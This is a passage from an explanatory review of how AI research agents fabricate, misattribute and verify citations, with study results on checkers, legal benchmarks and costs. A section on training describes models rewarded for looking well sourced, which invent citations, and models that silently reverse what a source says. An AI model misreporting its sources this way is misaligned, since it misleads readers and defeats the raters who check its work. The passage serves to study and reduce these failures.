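With DeepSeek, VeriTrace produced the most supported citations, but more than a quarter still failed. The systems use different models, so we can't conclude from this that the restrictions are useless. Zhao and colleagues reran three competitors on the same Qwen model but compared only report quality.

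None of their ablations (tests that remove part of a system to see what it contributes) isolates the restriction either. All five reduced versions keep the evidence store and the restricted writer, because Zhao and colleagues wanted to measure how the agent plans its search. A direct test would change only what the writer receives, giving it summaries without quotations in one version and all the quotations in the store in another.

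### Should developers fix the notes, the writer or the numbering?

A final score doesn't show where errors enter, because a missing citation and an invented fact lower it equally. AI-Q has far higher citation recall than MS-Agent, but if we multiply each system's failure rate by the share of its failures that were hallucinations, about 13 in 100 of AI-Q's sentences that needed a citation contained a hallucination, compared with about 8 for MS-Agent. MS-Agent's figure may be too low, because a citation error by the orchestrator can hide a fact invented at an earlier step. Still, MS-Agent's developers could start by having software replace note codes with web addresses, which wouldn't require a better model.

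Wrong citations are also a large part of the problem in commercial systems. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 100 questions chosen to provoke errors. When a cited source didn't support a claim, they searched everything else the agent had retrieved. They counted the claim as misattributed if they found support there and as fabricated if they didn't.

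| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% |

The other two agents, Qwen and Grok, had similar rates for both. Misattribution therefore made up between a third and two thirds of these errors, and better citations could have repaired those claims without changing the text. But Zhan and colleagues don't separate mixed-up citation numbers from badly chosen sources, and giving each source one number for the whole run would fix only the mixed-up numbers.

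For AI-Q, the evidence slightly favours replacing the notes, which raised recall as much as instructing the orchestrator did and raised precision more. Replacing them also removes the step with the highest error rate, along with inventions like the cloud commands, which the orchestrator can't detect if it sees only the note. Better numbering wouldn't catch those inventions, because their citations already led to the page the researcher meant to cite.

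## What does a separate verification pass catch and miss?

Replacing the notes or fixing the numbering prevents some errors, and a verification pass can look for the rest. A checker can ask three increasingly hard questions about each citation.

| Question | What the checker needs | Error it could catch in the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A database of publications, or the web and an archive of it | A paper that nobody published |
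| Does the quotation appear in the source? | The source's full text, with page numbers if the citation gives one | "Patients over 60" instead of "patients over 65" |
| Does the passage support the claim? | The whole claim, the passage, and enough of the surrounding text to understand it | "Reduces mortality" where the study found only an association |

Software can answer the second question with the string check described earlier. The third requires judgement, so developers usually give it to another language model, which can make mistakes of its own.

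### Telling dead links from invented ones

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether cited web addresses exist, using answers from ten commercial models and agents to the questions in DeepResearch Bench. Software requested every address and counted it as dead if the server returned an error or didn't respond. It didn't count "access forbidden" errors, because many publishers block automated visitors.

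A dead address may once have led to a real page, so the software looked up each one in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Rao and colleagues classified an address as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as invented if it had none.

| System | Addresses per question | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
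| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

These five include the models with the lowest and highest rates of invention among the ten. At these rates, Gemini's agent invented about 15 addresses per report and OpenAI's invented between one and two. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while Gemini's may blend parts of different addresses, but they couldn't inspect either system. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

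The archive test can't distinguish an invented address from a miscopied one. An address with one wrong character usually fails to load and has no archived copy, even if the model was given the right page. The test also counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, and accepts an invented address if the website redirects wrong addresses to its home page. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive raise those rates.

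They also tested 168,021 web addresses from three models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that 8.2% were dead. All of the addresses came from the models' search results, not the text of their answers, so the 8.2% rate mainly reflects how many dead links a search tool can supply.

### Letting the model correct its links

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that runs the same test, so the models could check and replace addresses while answering 435 questions. Dead links of both kinds fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

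The result for GPT-5.1 may be too favourable. A more detailed breakdown lists 1.8% of its addresses as probably invented and another 0.6% as stale, for a total of 2.4%. The breakdown may include addresses that the model proposed and later replaced, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The tool also couldn't classify 19.7% of GPT-5.1's addresses, mostly because websites blocked it. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of unclassified addresses from the earlier experiment in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, about another 2% of GPT-5.1's addresses were dead.

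A model also has to act on what the tool reports. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still weren't live.

### Checking the details of a reference

A reference can name a real paper but give the wrong year or authors. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that first searches scholarly databases for the closest real publication. A language model then compares the two and scores the match from 0 to 10. The checker labels the reference correct if it scores at least 7.25, invented if it scores below 1.25, and wrong in some details if it scores in between. The researchers chose these cut-offs using a separate set of references.

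The table gives F1 scores on 792 physics references, with errors that GPT-4o mini had introduced.

| Checker | Invented references | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 82.1 | 58.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search | 91.6 | 74.3 |
| CiteCheck, also with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 81.7 |

Without a record to compare a reference against, the checker must rely on its memory of the literature, the same memory that produces many false references. Small errors remain harder to detect because Khajavi and colleagues' checker must separate them from harmless differences, such as a shortened author list.

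### Quotations and holdings in legal filings

Legal citations are useful for testing the harder checks because they often give a page and a quotation as well as the case. They may also support a statement of what the court decided (the holding).

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,000 excerpts of American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. They inserted errors into half the excerpts and added 300 statements of holdings written by language models. The checkers were agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. The table shows the share of errors that three of these agents found.

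| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 100% | 93.5% | 58.1% |
| Name belongs to a different case | 100% | 83.8% | 49.1% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 31.0% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |

GPT-5 found the most errors but also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code.

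Gaps in the free database caused some of these false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% of them as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. GPT-5 did better partly because it searched elsewhere, for example for other decisions that cited the same case. As with the web archive, a missing record is only weak evidence that a source doesn't exist.

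Liu and colleagues made the false quotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, such as "exclusions" for "carve-outs". A string check against the source text would catch every one of these, but about a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Page numbers are often available only in commercial databases, which helps explain why the agents did so badly on citations to the wrong page.

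The agents also wasted effort. GPT-5 repeated an identical citation search in 39.7% of excerpts. In many of the misses that Liu and colleagues analysed, it reached its 30-step limit before checking the citation. But it also found some genuine mistakes by the lawyers, including "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*.

### The right case but the wrong page

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave the checker the text of the cited page, so access to the source was not a problem. He took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and replaced either the cited case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the passage.

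They caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The figures for briefs are less certain, because at most 145 of those citations gave a page.

In one example, a court opinion quotes the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context" from a case about Donald Trump's casinos. The quotation is on page 364, but Verma changed the citation to page 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and incorrectly wrote that the text "explicitly says" something similar.

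GPT-5 made this kind of false claim about the page in roughly two-thirds of the errors it missed. In 92% of its misses where the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A string check would have rejected those citations without any legal judgement.

Verma then told the checker to look for any quoted words on the page, to decide whether the page supported the specific claim rather than just covering the same topic, and not to claim that the page contained words it couldn't find. He also gave it an example of a wrong page from the right case. The table shows the results for court opinions.

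| Model | Wrong pages caught: before | After | Correct citations flagged: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the instructions made models more likely to flag any citation, correct or not, without making them better at telling the two apart. That describes Gemini 2.5 Flash well, but the share of errors Opus caught rose by 15 points, while the share of correct citations it flagged rose by only one.

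GPT-5 caught 14.1 points more errors in passages that contained a quotation and 10.5 points more in passages that didn't, so the gain didn't come only from checking quotations.

The true miss rates may be somewhat lower than these figures. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels for 88% of the court opinions and 84% of the briefs. Some of the "wrong" pages may therefore support the claim, and a model that accepted those pages would have been right.

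### Why hide the draft from the checker?

If the same model writes and checks a claim, it may rely on the same false memory both times. Having the claim in its input also makes the model more likely to repeat the claim's wording when describing the source.

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to reduce this influence. The model writes a draft, writes questions to test its facts, answers them and revises the draft. Suppose the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. One question would be "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" If the model can still see the draft, it may repeat the mistake. In the "factored" version, it answers each question separately without seeing the draft, which makes it more likely to give the right answer, Chicago.

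The original method relied on the model's memory, so it couldn't correct a fact that the model had learned wrongly. A citation checker could apply the same idea to a source. It would receive only the study's text and the question "What did the study find about the drug and mortality?" A later step would compare its answer, "an association with lower mortality in patients over 65", with the draft's "reduces mortality".

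Verma's checkers and those in the legal benchmark all saw the claim while they judged it, so neither study measures how much hiding it would help. One of GPT-5's mistakes suggests that hiding the claim wouldn't prevent every error. GPT-5 accepted a citation to the wrong page of *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 Supreme Court decision, and claimed that the page contained the phrase "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement", which appears elsewhere in the decision. GPT-5 may have recalled the phrase from training, which it could also do with the claim hidden.

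### How many bad citations get through?

Suppose a checker examines 2,000 citations, of which 200 point to the wrong page and 1,800 are correct, and software deletes every claim the checker flags. If the checker misses a share m of the wrong citations and flags a share f of the correct ones, the report keeps 200m wrong citations and loses 1,800f correct ones. The table uses Verma's rates for court opinions.

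| Checker | m | f | Bad citations left | Good citations lost | Bad share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 200 | 0 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 11.6% | 89 | 209 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5, added instructions | 31.2% | 16.9% | 62 | 304 | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 4.1% | 127 | 74 | 6.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, added instructions | 48.5% | 5.1% | 97 | 92 | 5.4% |

The checker that catches the most errors is not always the best one to use. GPT-5 roughly halves the share of bad citations but deletes 209 good claims while removing 111 bad ones. Opus with the added instructions leaves almost the same share of bad citations as GPT-5 and deletes fewer than half as many good claims.

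The number of errors in the draft also matters. If only 20 of the 2,000 citations were bad, GPT-5 would flag about 11 of them along with 230 good ones. Fewer than one in twenty of its flags would be right, so automatically deleting the flagged citations would do far more harm than good.

### Delete the claim, rewrite it or find another source?

Deleting a flagged claim stops the error from reaching the reader, but every false alarm then removes a useful claim. If software deletes only the citation, as VeriTrace does, the unsupported claim stays in the report.

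When the checker wrongly flags a sound claim, rewriting the sentence to stay closer to the source does less harm than deleting it, because the reader still gets the information. For the drug study, the model could change "reduces mortality" to "is associated with lower mortality". The source passage would then have influenced the sentence, even if the model wrote the first version from memory. But the new sentence needs its own check because the model can introduce another error, and rewriting can't help if the source contains nothing relevant.

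Replacing the citation is the right repair when the evidence exists but the report cites the wrong source, as with the misattributed claims that Zhan and colleagues counted. If the model wrote the claim from memory, finding a source afterwards is post-rationalisation, which can happen when OpenScholar adds citations to a finished draft. The search may also be one-sided. A system looking for a source that says a drug reduces mortality could find one favourable trial and ignore three that found no effect.

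Repeated attempts make a false match more likely. Suppose no available page supports a claim, but the system keeps trying pages from the same case until GPT-5 accepts one. At a miss rate of 44.5%, the chance that it accepts at least one of three wrong pages is 1 − 0.555³, or 83%, if its errors are independent. The added instructions lower this to 67%. The errors probably aren't fully independent, but each extra attempt can still produce a false match.

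The link correction that Rao and colleagues tested has a similar weakness. It pushed models to replace dead links with live ones, but the researchers didn't measure whether the new pages supported the claims. They also describe RARR, a 2023 system that searches the web for evidence about a claim and revises whatever the evidence doesn't support. This is safer than only looking for a new citation, because the system can change the claim to fit what it finds.

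None of these studies compares the three repairs on the same claims. Until one does, a cautious system could first search the material the agent has already read for evidence that supports or contradicts the claim. It could then rewrite the claim to match what it finds, and delete the claim only if it finds nothing relevant.

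## Does training teach models to add citations that do not support the claim?

A verification pass removes bad citations after the model has written them. If training causes a model to write bad citations, changing the training could prevent more of them than a verification pass catches.

In the later part of training, developers usually give a model example answers to imitate, then reward the answers that human or automated raters score highly. Suppose a false citation gets a bonus b when a rater doesn't open the source and a penalty L when the rater does. If raters open a share c of the sources, the citation's average reward is (1 − c)b − cL, which is positive when c is below b/(b + L). Even with a penalty four times the bonus, training would favour false citations if raters opened fewer than one source in five.

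Not knowing the right reference can't explain why a model would give a false one instead of none. Imitation could, because papers are full of references and a model trained to predict text will produce them too. To distinguish the reward hypothesis from imitation, we need to test what else it predicts. If it is right, a model should fabricate more after this later training than before it, even though it knows about as much. It should fabricate most when the user seems to want sources, and a reward that checks whether sources support the claims should reduce the problem.

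### The same models before and after training

Naboulsi tested the first two predictions on three families of open models, using one version of each from before the later training and three from successive stages of it. The questions covered American case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third of the questions had no real source, and for these Naboulsi searched four databases to confirm that no similar title existed. The models had no search tool. They answered each question by itself and again with added instructions, one of which asked for at least two academic citations. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one false citation, and as honest if it contained none at all.

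Software looked up the citations in databases, and an AI judge with web search examined those it couldn't confirm. Naboulsi at first accepted the confirmed citations without further checks. A blind check of 20 of them then found that 8 were fabricated, so the judge also examined the 6,852 confirmed citations that could still change an answer's score. Naboulsi recorded this change before running the main analysis and reports both sets of results.

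| Share of answers with a fabricated citation | Original scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Before later training, question alone | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Before later training, asked for citations | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| After later training, question alone | 31.7% | 34.2% |
| After later training, asked for citations | 57.2% | 73.7% |

Length doesn't explain the rise. When the prompt asked trained models for a long, detailed answer and didn't mention sources, 45.5% of answers contained a fabrication. A pilot had suggested the opposite, and the registered plan had no rule for interpreting such a result. Under Naboulsi's first draft of a rule, no outcome would have counted against the hypothesis. Reviewers noticed this, and under the final rule, a repeat of the pilot's result would have counted against the hypothesis.

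### Evidence against the reward hypothesis

Most of the increase came too early for a simple explanation based on reward. Compared with the original models, the odds of a fabrication were 10 times as high after training on example answers, and 17 times as high after training on preferences. The final stage did not raise the odds further. When models train on example answers, they only learn to imitate them, so raters' preferences don't affect them directly. Developers may have chosen examples that look well sourced, but that would be a different mechanism from reward.

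Naboulsi did not find the predicted concentration of fabrications on obscure but real works, and then noticed that the study had covered only 12 of the 23 planned model versions. This gave it a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more versions raised that chance to 83%. With those versions included, fabrication rose slightly less steeply on obscure works than on well-known ones.

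The original models are also a poor baseline for judging honesty because they seldom cite anything. Only 5.3% of answers from the original OLMo 2 13B contained a citation, compared with 76.3% from its final version. However, the original Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three added versions, cited heavily, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why it behaved like a trained model.

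Some of the effect arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a false one. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the fifteen-version analysis, the gap between trained and original models in their response to the request shrank from an odds ratio of 6.75 to 2.28.

To see what a careless rater might reward, Naboulsi built a simple evaluator that judged answers only by surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names looked plausible. It preferred the trained model's answer in 85.8% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure was 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. A rater who counts sources would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. Naboulsi didn't examine the rewards used to train these models, so it is unknown whether those rewards worked this way.

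The exact rates are uncertain because the judge caught 78% of the fabrications in a larger hand-checked sample, and only Naboulsi labelled that sample. The judge also checked only whether a cited work exists, so the study covers invented references but not real ones that fail to support the claim.

### A reward that ignores support

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, changed the reward itself. They trained small models to answer questions about tables and to cite the cells behind each step of their reasoning by row and column. The models first imitated 900 worked examples. They then wrote eight answers to each of 500 questions, and training strengthened whatever had produced the higher-scoring ones. The score was

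R = A + 0.3V + 0.5S + 0.2P − F.

- A is the answer's F1 (its word overlap with the correct answer).
- V is citation validity, the share of cited cells that exist in the table.
- S is support. Another model estimates the probability that the values in the cited cells establish the step, and S is the average over all steps.
- P discourages excessive citation. A step gets full marks for up to three cells and none for eight or more.
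- F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer in one step and cites one cell.

| Cited cell | S | Score | Score without the support term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right cell | 0.95 | 1.975 | 1.5 |
| An irrelevant cell in the table | 0.05 | 1.525 | 1.5 |
| A cell outside the table | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Without the support term, a model gains nothing by finding the right cell, because it could cite the top left cell every time and still get full marks for its citations. The results closely match what we would expect from this scoring.

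| Model | Training | Support | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Examples only | 0.234 | 0.576 |
| | Full reward | 0.977 | 0.619 |
| | Reward without support | 0.117 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | Examples only | 0.288 | 0.555 |
| | Full reward | 0.972 | 0.647 |
| | Reward without support | 0.031 | 0.638 |

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy report that citation validity stayed high without the support term, but they don't give the figures. When they removed the validity term instead, support fell only to 0.934 for Qwen and 0.938 for Llama. By then the models had learned to cite cells that exist.

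The paper describes the citations from models trained without the support term as "essentially random". But support was lower than after training on the examples alone, so the extra training made the citations worse. Perhaps the models learned to cite fewer cells per step, which would make a random choice less likely to include the right one. The effect on answer accuracy was tiny and went in opposite directions for the two models, so it is weak evidence about whether improving support reduces accuracy.

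The same small model scored support during training and in the final test, and no person checked its scores. This scorer had only the values in the cells. The number "15" alone is weak evidence that a team had 15 wins, even if it comes from the right cell, so the model being trained could raise its score by wording its steps to suit the scorer. The real improvement may be smaller than the table shows.

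The experiment shows that a reward can produce valid citations that don't support the text. However, its developers removed the support term on purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary training has the same gap. The search agents in the planting test had also learned from rewards that mostly ignored their citations, but most of them cited no worse than the original model.

### Training that changes what a source appears to say

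Training can also affect how a model reports a document it has been given. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents, each describing the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair were the same except that one made a claim the model should agree with and the other made a conflicting claim. Models had to summarise each document in one sentence.

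If a document says a study proved that 2 + 2 = 5, for example, a faithful summary repeats this. It may add a separate note that the claim is wrong. A summary that says the study proved 2 + 2 = 4 silently reverses the source. An AI judge labelled the summaries, and Zahraei and colleagues calculated

gap = share faithful when the model agrees − share faithful when it disagrees.

The table gives this gap in percentage points after each stage of training.

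| Model | Example answers | Preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The largest increase here came with preference training, unlike in Naboulsi's study. The errors also became harder to notice. On sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, silent reversals by Tülu 3 70B rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of summaries.

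Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference training teaches models not to pass on false or harmful claims, and that models then apply this lesson even when they should only report what a document says. The cause therefore doesn't seem to be a reward for looking well sourced. To test their explanation, they rebuilt the preference pairs for Tülu 3 8B so that a faithful summary of a disagreeable document was the better answer. Rerunning only the preference training with these pairs cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Naboulsi says this kind of experiment is missing for citations.

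Two other results complicate this explanation. The reward model that Tülu's developers released scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of pairs on sensitive subjects, compared with 97.4% on matters of opinion, so it didn't generally reward misreporting. When Zahraei and colleagues removed safety examples from the training data, the overall gap after preference training fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, although the improvement on sensitive documents was larger, at 7.5 points.

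The test documents were also unusually forceful. When models were given 328 real posts containing health misinformation, they silently reversed the claim in only 2 of 4,592 responses. Their direct summaries were still unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time, mostly because they softened the claim. But the judge was told to count phrases such as "according to the document" as softening, and such phrases are good practice in a cited report.

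### Does asking for the exact words help?

Zahraei and colleagues also asked models to extract each document's main conclusion exactly as stated. For most of the open models, this produced the smallest gaps of any format they tried. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 45.4 points, compared with 32.3 for summaries, and was the largest they measured for any model and format.

Some of Sonnet's failures may have been harmless to readers. When it summarised sensitive documents it should disagree with, it openly refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. The extraction test also had the model copy the sentence itself. Software that looked up the sentence would have prevented changes to its wording, but not refusals.

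Telling models to report only what the document states, without adding any judgement, improved faithfulness for ten of fifteen models. But Gemma 3 12B's share of faithful responses fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. On documents about social bias, this model had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which the judge accepted. The new instruction ruled out disclaimers. A better format might give the model one field for the source's claim and another for its own objections.

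### What an output format can correct

If training has made a model tend to cite whether or not it has support, a format can still guarantee a real passage and an exact quotation. But it can't make the model search more thoroughly for the right passage. Similarly, requiring cited cells to exist didn't make the table models find the right ones.

A strict format could even increase the pressure to cite. A rule that every sentence needs a source resembles the prompt that more than doubled fabrication in Naboulsi's trained models, although those models had no real sources to cite. Allowing the writer to admit that a source is missing should help. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9% across all twelve versions. A report writer could, for example, mark a claim "no source found", as long as neither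 the software nor the people rating the report treat that mark as a failure.

Changing the inclination itself requires training that rewards the model for citing sources that support its claims, and a person or program has to judge whether they do. Developers could use the checker from a verification pass. But a model trained to satisfy a checker may learn to produce unsupportive citations that the checker misses, as well as learning to cite better. Developers would need a different judge, preferably with some human checks, to find out which it had learned.

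## What do these methods cost in readability, coverage and money?

When the first version of Ai2 Scholar QA found little relevant material, it discussed its quotations anyway and failed to answer the question. Singh and colleagues also noticed that the experts' marking criteria called for background information in over 30% of the benchmark's questions, even though the question might not ask for it. They therefore began every report with a background section and allowed text from the model's memory if it was labelled.

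Readers evidently want some text that a search on the question's topic won't return. A report on a new way to train image classifiers may need a sentence on what a classifier is, which specialist papers often don't explain. A textbook would support that sentence, but the system hasn't searched for one. Its developers can pay for another search, let the model write from memory, or leave out the explanation.

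A model can supply from memory much of what experts ask for. With no sources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.5 for covering the experts' points, compared with 58.0 for Scholar QA running on the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower alone (50.4) than Scholar QA did when running on it (52.6). Singh and colleagues don't report a score for the version that wrote only from quotations, so we can't tell how much content that restriction left out.

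### From exact quotation to free paraphrase

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, tested how far an answer should depart from its sources' wording. They collected 480 questions of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and medical questions from consumers.

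GPT-4 first wrote an answer made mostly of exact quotations, then rewrote it in three increasingly free ways. For comparison, the researchers tested plain lists of extracts, GPT-4 answers written without sources and given citations afterwards, and Google's Gemini with its "double-check" feature.

| Type of answer | What the model may do | Average words | Sentences fully supported by their citations |
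|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | Nothing; the reader gets passages from the sources | 236 | not applicable |
| Quoted | Join exact quotations with a few words of its own | 57 | 90.3% |
| Paraphrased | Reword the quotations, keeping all their content | 60 | 88.7% |
| Condensed | Leave out details and draw conclusions | 33 | 85.2% |
| Free | Add information of its own | 38 | 76.2% |
| GPT-4, cited afterwards | Write without sources | 34 | 43.5% |
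| Gemini | Not disclosed | 48 | 16.8% |

(The last column follows from the counts of failures. The averages that Worledge and colleagues give for the last two rows are 43.4% and 15.0%.)

Thirty-one workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. They also judged whether the citations supported everything in each sentence, while the researchers timed them. No worker checked citations for the same question in more than one form, because familiarity would have made later checks faster.

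Workers rated freer answers as more useful. Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness ratings were over 200% higher for GPT-4 answers with citations added afterwards than for the extracts. A rating from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so they presumably rescaled it or used the share of answers with the top rating. The workers couldn't always tell whether an answer was correct, so their ratings partly reflect how convincing it was.

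Quoted answers did better than this headline figure suggests. In the samples that the researchers examined, between 69% and 81% received the top rating for usefulness, depending on the kind of question. The weaker ones had different faults:

- Asked whether two films had directors from the same country, the model quoted four facts about the films and directors but never said "no".
- An explanation of the Episcopal Church for a third-grader included the words "bicameral" and "synodical".
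- An answer about how often to test blood sugar also quoted instructions for pricking a finger and using a test strip.

When a quoted answer fell short, the paraphrased version received the top rating 65.4% of the time, and the condensed version 89.6%. Much of the benefit therefore came from letting the model leave things out and state a conclusion, neither of which requires adding facts.

Workers took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one. Sentences from GPT-4's answers, which had citations added afterward, took about three times as long as quoted ones. Those answers had 3.14 citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.19 for quoted answers, so workers had more to read. But Gemini's sentences also took longer to check than the quoted, paraphrased, condensed and free ones, even though Gemini gave only one citation per cited sentence.

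These times are per sentence, and the condensed answers had fewer sentences (776 in total, compared with 1,381 in the quoted answers). A condensed answer would therefore take longer to check overall only if its sentences took more than 1.78 times as long to check as quoted ones.

The source-based system also answered fewer questions when its search failed. In a sample of 300 questions that required a search, it declined 44, mostly because it hadn't found anything suitable, while GPT-4 without sources declined four. When the researchers supplied suitable passages for another 300 questions, the source-based system answered them all.

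The accuracy figures are out of date, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and current ones quote much more reliably. The finding about extra checking time may still hold, since a reader still has to compare a reworded sentence with its source. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Comparing a longer report with a more cautious one

Suppose two systems answer the same question, for which experts have listed 100 points a complete answer should cover. Each supported claim covers a different point.

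| | Longer report | Cautious report |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 60 |
| Supported claims | 80 | 57 |
| Unsupported claims | 20 | 3 |
| Share of claims supported | 80% | 95% |
| Topic coverage | 80% | 57% |

A developer can make the cautious system look clearly better by publishing only the share of supported claims, or clearly worse by publishing only topic coverage. The choice between the two systems depends on how much harm an unsupported claim does. If each supported claim adds 1 and each unsupported claim subtracts *h*, the reports score 80 − 20*h* and 57 − 3*h*. The scores are equal when *h* is 23/17, about 1.35. A doctor choosing a dose would probably set *h* far higher and prefer the cautious report. A researcher who plans to read the cited papers anyway might prefer the longer one.

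Counting supported claims can overstate topic coverage, because a report can repeat itself. If 30 of the longer report's supported claims only restated others, it would cover 50 distinct points and score lower on both measures. Evaluators therefore need a list of required points that doesn't come from either report.

Some of the methods described earlier make a system more likely to produce the cautious report. ACL-Verbatim leaves out much of the relevant text, and a checker that deletes whatever it flags also removes good claims. Canedo's experiment gives only weak evidence that asking for evidence first makes answers less accurate.

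### Tokens, delay and price

Developers usually pay for a model by the token, with separate prices for the text it reads and the text it writes. Each quotation the model writes out therefore adds to the cost of the output. We can estimate how much from the number and average length of each model's claims and quotations in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues (2026).

| Model | Quotations per answer | Characters of claims per answer | Characters of quotations per answer |
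|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8 | 711 | 844 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3 | 476 | 657 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2 | 793 | 628 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.1 | 499 | 596 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.0 | 363 | 329 |

Typing the quotations roughly doubled the length of the answers. Opus typed around 210 tokens of quotation per question, assuming about four characters per token. This may still be a small part of the total output, because most of the models also reasoned before answering, and developers normally pay for that text too. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, could use up to 16,384 tokens for reasoning.

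Software can supply the same quotations for less. According to Anthropic's current documentation, quoted text returned by its citations feature doesn't count as output tokens, or as input tokens when developers send it back later in the conversation. The feature slightly increases the input because it adds instructions and divides up the documents. The model still has to write a pointer to each passage. If each pointer took 10 tokens, Opus's average of 4.8 quotations would need about 48 output tokens instead of 210. Writing fewer tokens should also take less time, but Anthropic gives no figures for this.

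Longer quotations also cost the developer little. The 27% increase that Zhang and colleagues saw when they asked for fuller support would turn 210 tokens into about 267, but it would give the reader 27% more evidence to read.

An extra pass can cost much more than generating quotations, because the model may have to reread the sources. One guideline section in the clinical test is 5,405 characters long, and the system retrieved about four sections per question. If that length is typical, the model read about 5,700 tokens of source text each time. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, generating 210 tokens of quotation costs as much as reading 1,050 tokens, less than a fifth of the cost of rereading the sources. Anthropic allows documents to be stored between passes, which could narrow this gap.

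Published figures for complete systems give a rough idea of the total:

| System | Work involved | Reported cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 Scholar QA (2025) | Extracts quotations paper by paper, plans sections, then writes them in turn | $0.50 and 2.5 minutes for a report of about 2,400 words |
| PaperTrail (2026) | Writes an answer, splits it into claims and matches them with claims from papers | About 90 seconds per question |

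Scholar QA received 30,200 questions in its first nine weeks, which would have cost about $15,000 at $0.50 each. The first section of a report appears after 50 seconds on average, so users can start reading before the rest is finished. Singh and colleagues found that some reasoning models covered more of the experts' points when they answered from memory, but noted that these models would be slower and more expensive.

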